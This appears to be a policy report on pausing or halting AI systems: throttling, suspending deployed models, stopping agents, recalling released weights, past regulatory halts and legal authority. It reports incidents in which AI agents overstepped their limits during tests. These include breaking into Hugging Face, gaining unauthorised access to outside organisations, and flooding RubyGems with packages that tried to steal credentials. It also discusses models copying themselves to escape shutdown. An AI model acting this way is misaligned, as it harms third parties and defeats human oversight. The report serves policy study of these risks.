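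Throttling software counts each account's requests or tokens and refuses more once the account reaches its limit. A regulator could use this mechanism to set a lower limit for everyone, or only for risky uses such as agents that run for hours without supervision. A lower limit would reduce harms that depend on volume, such as automated hacking of thousands of websites, and give staff more time to notice a problem. It would do little to prevent harms that require only one answer, such as someone making a pathogen after the model supplies a missing step. To prevent those, a company would have to block the subject or withdraw the model.

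Companies can also return users to an earlier version of a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which includes this option and, as a last resort, removing the model from the market or deleting it. The evaluators gave the developer's policy on halting development a score of 25 percent, partly because it does not specify what would trigger a pause.

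Suspending a deployed model hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. When the model went offline, running sessions failed and new requests fell back to another model, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026). Axios described the blackout as "deeply jarring" for developers and even for non-technical users. A substitute model reduces the disruption for someone drafting emails, but it helps less when a business has tested its software with one particular model, since the replacement may follow the same instructions differently.

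The Pentagon's dependence on Claude shows how long careful replacement can take. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that removing Anthropic's technology from military systems would probably take at least three months. Operators would have to change how they supplied data and check that the new models worked as expected. They could switch Claude off far sooner, but would then have to work without a replacement for part of that time.

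Some of this harm is avoidable. OpenAI normally gives customers notice before it retires a model, so they have time to move to another one. A regulator could give customers similar notice when the danger is not immediate, and keep overnight suspensions for emergencies. It could also require companies to keep an older, approved model ready as a substitute.

### Agents in the middle of a task

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, which made shutdown a political question. Within days, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Perez reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own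 agents only four days later.

An agent is a model inside a loop of ordinary software. The software sends the model a description of the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns the next action, which the software carries out and adds to the record with its result. Choosing each new action requires another request to the model, so a company that serves the model from its own machines can stop every agent that relies on it by refusing those requests. An agent's operator can also stop it by ending the loop or revoking the passwords and permissions that let it act.

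None of these steps undoes what the agent has already done. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's appointments from an old booking system to a new one and deleting each old entry as it goes. If the company cuts off the model halfway through, half the appointments are in one system and half in the other. The agent may also have rented servers or started programs that keep running without it. A better stop would let the agent finish the current entry and then wait, or restore the old system from a backup, but someone has to prepare for either in advance.

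An agent can also give parts of its job to other agents, which may use different models from different companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes contract terms for controlling agents, notes that an operator may have to intervene with each agent separately. If ending a task would cause a large loss, it suggests limiting what the agent may do instead. For example, the hospital's agent could keep reading appointments but lose permission to delete them.

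Faster technical controls are coming. Nvidia says its Sentry design, which monitors an agent from separate hardware, can quarantine the agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted area. That would be far faster than any human, but the claim is Nvidia's own, and the control works only where an operator has installed it.

Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 percent of those, he found that nobody stopped the system at all. For harms involving information or money, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional, but for agents it was mostly the technical ability to stop them. The 80 percent figure probably overstates the problem, since a system that somebody stops early is less likely to cause a recorded incident. The difference between agents and other systems is more informative,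 and it suggests that giving a regulator legal powers would not be enough for agents.

### Why released weights cannot be recalled

A developer that has published a model's weights can still take down its own download page, and hosting sites and cloud companies can refuse to carry the model. These steps would make the model harder for new users to find, but people who already have the file can pass it on.

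Controlling hardware gives a regulator little power over a deployed model, because a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. Barnett gives a size of one terabyte for the leading open models, which would fit in the memory of 13 chips like those Meta used for Llama 3. Two ordinary AI servers with eight chips each could hold such a model and leave some memory for running it. Copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit internet connection takes a little over two hours. A government might find a cluster of 100,000 chips by its electricity use alone, but probably not two servers in an office.

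Secret copies are a problem even for models that the developer never releases. If a government orders a company to delete a dangerous model, an inspector can confirm that the file is gone from a particular server, but cannot search every drive the company's staff have ever used. Looking for the file's fingerprint would not help much, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Training also creates extra copies, because many groups of chips hold the model at once and engineers save checkpoints throughout. Barnett adds that even if a tamper-proof log recorded every step of training, someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, and that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider.

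He concludes that verified deletion is an unsolved problem. He thinks that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch the developer for signs that it was still using the model or that copies were leaking out. This would involve monitoring chips, and he thinks it would be much cheaper never to train the model.

The hardest case would be a model that could copy itself to new servers and obtain computing power without human help. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), an earlier paper by Barnett and two colleagues, describes shutting down a dangerous system as relatively straightforward if it is confined to data centres. Barnett warns that stopping a system that had spread could be extraordinarily difficult. He cites a RAND study of extreme measures, such as shutting down the global internet, and thinks even these might not work.

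Barnett sets a high standard because he has in mind rival states that each need proof that the other has no hidden copy. A regulator dealing with a company in its own country could accept weaker evidence, such as access logs and sworn statements from staff, backed by heavy penalties for lying. A temporary pause does not require deleting the weights, which the company would need to resume and investigators might want to examine. The company could encrypt them and leave the key with the regulator or another outside party until the pause ended, though this would not lock up any copy that someone had made beforehand.

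## When have authorities halted an AI system before?

Authorities have halted AI systems many times, and the companies have usually complied within days. Regulators have cut off public access to chatbots, stopped companies from training on particular people's data, and made companies destroy finished models. Most of the systems came back within weeks or months, after the company changed something the regulator had objected to. As far as anyone outside government knows, no authority has stopped a frontier training run. The closest case is OpenAI's training pause in July 2026, which Sam Altman attributed to a security incident rather than an order.

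| Case | What stopped | Order or request | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Everalbum, 2021 | Face-recognition models | Order, by settlement | Permanent | Company had to delete the models, and built a new one without the data |
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Access | Order | Four weeks | Returned with privacy notices, an objection form and an age check |
| US, Rite Aid, 2023 | Use of face recognition, and the models | Order, by settlement | Five years for use | Company had to delete images and models |
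| Ireland, Meta, 2024 | Training data | Pressure from the regulator | Eleven months | Training on Europeans' posts began in May 2025 |
| Brazil, Meta, 2024 | Training data | Order | Two months | Training allowed with notice and an easier opt-out |
| Ireland, X, 2024 | Training data | Court case, then an undertaking | Permanent for three months of posts | Grok stayed available |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | Access | Order | Open-ended | App left Italian app stores |
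| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | New downloads | Recommendation | Ten weeks | Returned with a new privacy policy |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Access | Orders | About three weeks and 12 days | Returned after new safeguards |
| US, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Access | Order | 19 days for Fable 5 | Returned with a new classifier |
| US, GPT-5.6, 2026 | Public release | Request | About two weeks | Released after government testing |
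| US, cryptography, 2026 | Research | Reported request | Unknown | Companies restricted their findings and announced no pause |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It used an emergency power under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, and had not told people it was doing so. It also complained that ChatGPT gave false information about real people and that nothing kept children from using it. Ten days before the order, a software fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations.

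OpenAI could not serve Italians without processing their data, so it blocked visitors from Italy almost at once. It risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. On April 11, the Garante published conditions for lifting the order, and on April 28 the chatbot returned to Italy. OpenAI had added a notice about its use of personal data, a form for objecting to that use, and an age check for Italian users. It had also let users everywhere switch off their chat history, which kept those conversations out of training.

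After four weeks, ChatGPT was much the same chatbot with new forms and notices, not the more capable system expected under the argument from learning. Throughout that time, OpenAI could still train new models, and people outside Italy kept using ChatGPT. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company contested.

### What Italian programmers did during the ban

The ban began suddenly and applied only in Italy, so economists could measure its effects by comparing Italians with their neighbours. In April 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky examined the activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They used difference-in-differences, a method that here subtracts the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy. This removes changes common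 to all three countries, such as a slow week before Easter.

The study's main measure was releases, finished versions of a program that other people can install. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4 percent published a release on a given day. In the first two working days after the ban, that share rose by 0.2 percentage points in Austria and France and fell by about 1.0 in Italy. The estimated effect was therefore a drop of 1.2 points, or half the usual rate, and it disappeared within days.

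That result led to the claim that the ban had halved programmers' output, which the data do not really support. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear effect on the programmers' total activity, or on any measure for programmers who listed no organisation. They then replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. This time they found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, who did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT, possibly because they had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise.

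Another study of the ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the ban began. The studies used different samples and measures, and the early effects they describe cover only a few days. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy, so programmers still had some AI help. It remains unclear whether the ban made programmers more or less productive, but the evidence makes a large, lasting loss unlikely.

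Some Italians got around the ban. OpenAI identified visitors from Italy by their internet addresses, and a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user seem to be in another country. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries that had behaved similarly before the ban. They found a significant rise in Google searches about VPNs and in the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. In the later paper, they called their evidence of circumvention "tentative". People who search for a VPN may never install one, or may want it for another purpose.

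*Beyond Code* explains that circumvention also makes the ban's effects harder to measure, because an average for Italy includes people who never lost access. For example, if a fifth of Italian users had got around the ban and lost nothing, a measured fall of 8.7 percent would mean a fall of about 10.9 percent for everyone else.

How much it matters that users can get around a pause depends on its purpose. The Garante wanted OpenAI to change how it handled personal data, and people using VPNs didn't reduce the pressure on the company. But if a regulator blocked a model because it could help people make weapons, the few users determined enough to get around the block might be the people it was worried about. The regulator would then have to require the company to withdraw the model everywhere, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or to check who its users were.

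### Companies based abroad

OpenAI cooperated with Italy partly because it wanted Italian customers. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, was less cooperative. When the Garante asked in January 2025 what personal data it collected, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which made it harder for new users to get.

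South Korea's privacy regulator had more success by recommending a suspension. DeepSeek admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law, and it suspended new downloads on February 15. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without consent. Downloads resumed on April 28, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

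Neither country's action covered the model itself. DeepSeek had published R1's weights on January 20, so other companies could offer it from their own servers, and Microsoft added it to its cloud the day before the Italian order. This was a reasonable outcome for a privacy regulator, since a European company running R1 on European servers need not send any data to China. But such an action would achieve very little for a regulator worried about what R1 could do.

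In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, whose maker was then called xAI, because people were using it to make fake sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia's communications regulator had sent X and xAI notices on January 3 and 8 asking for preventive action (The Vibes, 2026). Indonesia restricted access on January 10 and Malaysia the next day, making them the first countries to act against Grok (Fortune, 2026). Malaysia restored access by January 23 and Indonesia around the start of February. An Indonesian official said the authorities would keep checking X's new "layered" safeguards (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

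A foreign company with little to lose in a country can ignore that country's regulator. In December 2021, France's data protection authority ordered Clearview AI, an American company that collects photos of faces from the web, to stop collecting images of people in France and to delete those it had. Clearview did not respond. The regulator fined it €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million in 2023 because it still had not complied. Clearview had no office in Europe and no consumer app to block. The companies most likely to train frontier models have far more to lose abroad, although an American company might still defy a small country if the issue mattered enough to it.

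### Orders about training data

Regulators have also stopped companies from training on particular data. In 2024, Meta planned to train its models on the public posts of adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe, starting on June 26. A privacy group filed complaints in eleven countries. Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees Meta for the whole EU because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. After what the Commission called intensive engagement, Meta paused the plan on June 14, though the Commission had not issued a formal order.

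The pause lasted more than eleven months in the EU. Meta improved its notices to users, simplified the form for objecting and added measures to remove personal details from the data. It began training on Europeans' posts on May 27, 2025, a few days after a German court refused to block it. Meta had paused in Britain at the same time, but announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead there.

On July 2, 2024, Brazil's data protection authority issued a formal order suspending the part of Meta's new privacy policy that allowed AI training on Brazilians' posts. It set a fine of 50,000 reais, about $9,000, for each day Meta failed to comply. Meta earned roughly $450 million a day that year, so the fine alone is very unlikely to have persuaded it to comply. The company also withdrew its generative AI features in Brazil while it negotiated, though the order had not required this. The authority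 lifted the suspension on August 30, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier to opt out, and exclude the data of anyone under 18.

In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court to suspend X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, which X had allowed through a setting that was on by default. It was the first time the Commission had used this urgent power. Within days, X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May 7 and August 1, and in September it made the commitment permanent. The Commission did not announce any requirement that xAI withdraw or retrain a version of Grok already trained on those posts. xAI released a new version, Grok-2, on August 13, five days after X's first undertaking.

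People kept posting on Facebook and X during these pauses, but Meta's engineers left Europeans' posts out of its training data. When Meta began training on those posts in 2025, it could use what people had written before and during the pause. This kind of data pause protects people while a regulator settles the terms, but the company ultimately loses little data.

The pauses did not stop Meta from training on other data, either. On July 23, 2024, while the European and Brazilian pauses were in force, Meta released the largest version of Llama 3. Most of a language model's training text comes from other sources, so a developer that loses one can usually continue without it. A regulator that wanted to stop the training run would need an order that covered training on any data.

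### Orders to delete finished models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has made companies destroy models. It acts under a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and reasons that a company should not keep what it gained from improperly obtained data. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users.

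Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, is a clearer example. According to the FTC, the company told users it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default. The company then used faces from their photos to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. In a settlement the FTC announced in January 2021, Everalbum agreed to delete the models it had developed with users' photos and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. But the order didn't keep the company out of face recognition. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a new model in September 2020 that used none of Ever's photos.

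In 2022, the FTC fined the company formerly known as Weight Watchers $1.5 million and required it to delete models built on data from children as young as eight, whose parents had not given permission. The Rite Aid case, in December 2023, comes closer to a pause, because the pharmacy chain agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years. It also agreed to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. The FTC said that Rite Aid's cameras had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, more often in neighbourhoods where most residents were Black or Asian.

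These were fairly small models with narrow uses, and their owners had settled with the FTC. Deleting a frontier model over one improper source of data would cost much more, because the company would have to repeat the whole training run without that source. A regulator might well hesitate to demand deletion over a privacy violation, but it might not hesitate if the model endangered the public.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

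The US government intervened in the release of frontier models several times in 2026. In April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An executive order of June 2 set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the framework was still incomplete in late June, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

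Anthropic told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on June 9, and officials did not object, a source close to the company told Axios. Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, showed officials a way around the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department issued its order the next day under export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods to other countries. Under these rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers abroad.

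Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed its grounds. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the frontier. After testing the technique that Amazon had found, Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could write the one working attack in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but that alone does not show that the order was a mistake.

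The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26, it let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, so Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give foreigners access, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW, citing Lutnick's letter, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, among other things. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

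Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to offer the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first request of its kind. OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies on June 26 and said it did not think such a process should become the "long-term default". Axios reported that the Commerce Department's centre tested the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

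OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse. Tom's Hardware reported that, according to sources who spoke to The Information, Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval. The same department had also just taken the best model of OpenAI's main rival offline. A request from a government that has recently forced another company to comply can work much like an order, but the company has no document to challenge in court and the public may never hear of it.

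There may have been other cases. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but does not name them or say whether they include the ones above. If he is right, the government has held back models more often than the public cases suggest. Still, a finished model has already been trained by the time the government rejects it.

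### The reported pause in cryptography research

The New York Times reported on December 3, 2026, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt research on one subject, cryptography, and to confine any further work on it to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and that the request was already some weeks old.

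VandeHei reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government that their work on the mathematics behind encryption was going much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them did.

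In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause or mention any request for one, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

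Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Two news organisations had reported the request, but neither named its sources. A request about one subject would not necessarily slow AI in general, so the accounts may conflict less than they seem to.

A pause like this would be difficult to define. The companies found the weaknesses while checking what new models could do before releasing them. Stopping all such work would also stop the tests that warned the government, and might leave a dangerous ability undiscovered until the public had the model. A general model that is good at mathematics would also keep its skill after the cryptography team stopped work, and anyone else in the company could ask it the same questions. The internal safeguards the companies describe could prevent some of this by having the model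 refuse. That would be a limited research pause, and the companies could continue to train and sell their models while it was in place.

A halt to cryptography research would be harder to check than Italy's block on ChatGPT, which anyone in Rome could confirm by trying to open the website. The research may involve only a few people, some mathematics and a model already running on the company's servers. The NSA would have to rely largely on what the companies told it, unless it placed its own staff inside them.

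## Who has the legal power to order a pause?

The European Union, the United States and China can each make a company withdraw an AI model from public use, but none of them has a law that expressly lets a regulator stop a training run. EU law largely exempts work on a model before its release. A US president could try to halt training under emergency statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, but the companies would have good grounds to sue. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, deals mainly with systems already in use.

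| Law | Status | Stopping deployment | Stopping training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Yes, in the EU | Probably not before release |
| US export controls | In force | Yes in practice, as with Fable 5 | Only indirectly |
| Defense Production Act (US) | Existing statute that Congress must renew periodically | Untested | Arguable but untested |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US) | In force | Possible where foreigners have an interest | Weak case |
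| China's generative AI rules | In force since 2023 | Yes | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Proposed | Yes, after an incident | Not expressly |
| UK data-centre amendment | Proposed | Yes, in British data centres | Yes, in British data centres |

### What the European Commission can order

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, handles most of the enforcement. Companies with the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society. A model is presumed to be among the most powerful if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

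Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission's powers increase in steps. The Commission can first demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Finally, under Article 93 of the Act, it can request that a company comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

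*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July, lets the Commission's evaluators demand the same access as a company's own employees, including access to the weights and the machines that host them. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Before these powers took effect, the EU had to ask companies for access. According to The Next Web, it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026.

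The ordinary procedure is fairly slow. The Commission prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. Before it can fine a company, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. But if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens any proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The regulation sets no minimum waiting period for such an order, but the Commission must have initial evidence that the company broke the rules. If a company had followed every rule and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to rely instead on Article 93, which allows it to request a withdrawal where "necessary and appropriate".

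Article 93 does not mention training, but the Commission might still get a training pause by agreement. Most leading Western developers, though not Meta, have signed a voluntary code of practice on complying with the Act. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the Commission raised a concern and the company offered to suspend a training run, the Commission could make that offer legally binding. Imposing a suspension on a company that refused would be much harder.

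### Does the AI Act cover work inside a company?

The main obstacle is an exemption for research. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Training a new model seems to fall within this exemption. Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research.

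The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when the model reaches the market, so on its wording it does not cover a company that keeps retraining a model already on sale. The Commission may have more power over continual learning than over an ordinary training run. That would weaken the argument from learning, according to which systems that change after release are the ones that cannot be paused.

The Act may cover models that companies use internally but have not released, though this is disputed. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Pistillo, of the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, argues in detail that the Act can cover such models. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. Its preamble adds that a model counts as being on the market once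 its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The scientific exemption applies only where science is the sole purpose, and the preamble treats research aimed at products separately. On this reading, a company that used an unreleased model to write its commercial software would have to follow the Act.

There are also good arguments against this reading. The same preamble excludes a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The definition also refers to use in the EU, whereas most frontier companies do most of their work in the United States. Pistillo considers the question open, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house. Pistillo's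 reading is plausible for a model that a company's European staff use every day. It is harder to apply to a test in a Californian laboratory, and harder still to a training run, before anyone has put the model to use.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in summer 2026 made this a practical dispute. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing. The Commission was already in talks with both companies on July 31, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent AI developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

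OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over some documents, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

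By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Some lawyers say the research exemption leaves the Commission without authority over either incident, because both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks properly. The think tank LawAI points to another possible basis for action in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. OpenAI released one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on July 9, while the incident was under way. Some legal writers think that a company must follow the Act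 from the start of a model's development if it intends to sell the model in the EU, and that only enforcement has to wait for the launch. If they are right, the Commission could penalise a company after release for what it did during training, but it still could not have stopped the run.

The Commission also has to find out about a problem before it can act. Companies must report "serious incidents", but the Act's definition fits physical damage better than hacking. LawAI reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about one in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages. Some tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

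Staffing and politics may limit the Commission as much as the wording of the Act does. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most powerful models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, expects any decisive action to anger Washington. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. The Commission might therefore hesitate to withdraw a leading American model, even with a strong legal case.

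### Could a US president stop a training run?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to slow frontier development. It is less clear whether the government could do this lawfully, because Congress has not given any agency general authority over frontier models. A president would have to rely on statutes that do not mention AI training.

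Export controls, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, would not ordinarily stop an American company from training a model with American staff. But they also cover a company's foreign employees, so a similar order about an unfinished model could slow its training by removing part of the team. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

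The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a more direct route. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. It is best known for increasing production, as with medical supplies in the pandemic. In 2023, an executive order by President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, but it did not give the government power to stop those runs. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

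The Act can also be used to restrict production and the use of materials. During the Korean War, the government used it to limit civilian use of steel, copper and aluminium. Commerce Department regulations under the Act allow directives ordering a company to stop producing an item or using particular facilities. An even closer precedent dates from October 1942, when the government used an earlier allocation law to close most of the country's gold mines to free miners and equipment for more useful metals. The mines stayed closed until 1945.

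In all these cases, the government wanted the resources for something else. An AI pause would leave the chips idle, or at least keep them from one use, and a court might doubt that this counts as allocating them. The government would have a stronger case if it ordered a company to move its chips from training to defence work, such as finding and repairing flaws in critical software. The training run would then stop for lack of chips. But the defence work would have to be real, since a judge could tell if the government had invented a need for 100,000 chips.

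The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA, is a weaker basis for ordering a pause. A president who declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad can block a wide range of transactions, but only those involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A president could therefore use it much more easily to stop a Chinese company from renting American chips for a training run than to stop an American company from using its own. A president might argue that a company's foreign shareholders or customers give foreigners an interest in the run, but this would be a very broad reading of the law. IEEPA also exempts informational materials. Partly because of that exemption, a federal judge blocked a ban on new downloads of TikTok on September 27, 2020.

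### What the Supreme Court's tariff ruling implies

In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not allow the president to impose tariffs. The government had argued that a power to "regulate" imports included a power to tax them. Three justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The other three relied on an ordinary reading of the statute.

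The ruling makes it harder to defend an industry-wide training pause under either statute. Such a pause would cost companies billions of dollars, neither statute mentions AI, and no president has used them in this way. A court could treat that lack of precedent as a sign that Congress never granted the power. But the case was about a tax. IEEPA expressly allows a president to "prevent or prohibit" transactions, so a ban is closer to its wording than a tariff was. The requirement of a foreign interest would probably be a bigger problem for a pause than the ruling.

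A ruling against the government might also come too late to help the companies. Trump imposed the first of the tariffs in February 2025, and the government collected them for about a year before the Supreme Court struck them down. A six-month pause could be over before the justices heard the case, so the companies would have to persuade a lower court to block the order immediately, as TikTok did. Judges are often reluctant to do that when the government cites national security.

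### Constitutional objections

A president could not justify the order by the emergency alone if no statute supported it. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

Companies could also argue that a halt violates their freedom of speech. US courts have held that computer code can be speech, but they give the government more room to regulate what code does than the ideas it expresses. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore be easier to defend than an order based on the opinions a model might give. Courts also consider the government's motive. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain.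 According to LawAI, federal judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism. In a related case, an appeals court sided with the government, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. A president who halted only one critic's training run could expect a similar challenge.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, but courts have been fairly tolerant of temporary halts. In 1958, the Supreme Court ruled that the gold-mine owners were not entitled to compensation. In 2002, it held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, although owners could still argue their individual cases. A six-month pause would be much shorter.

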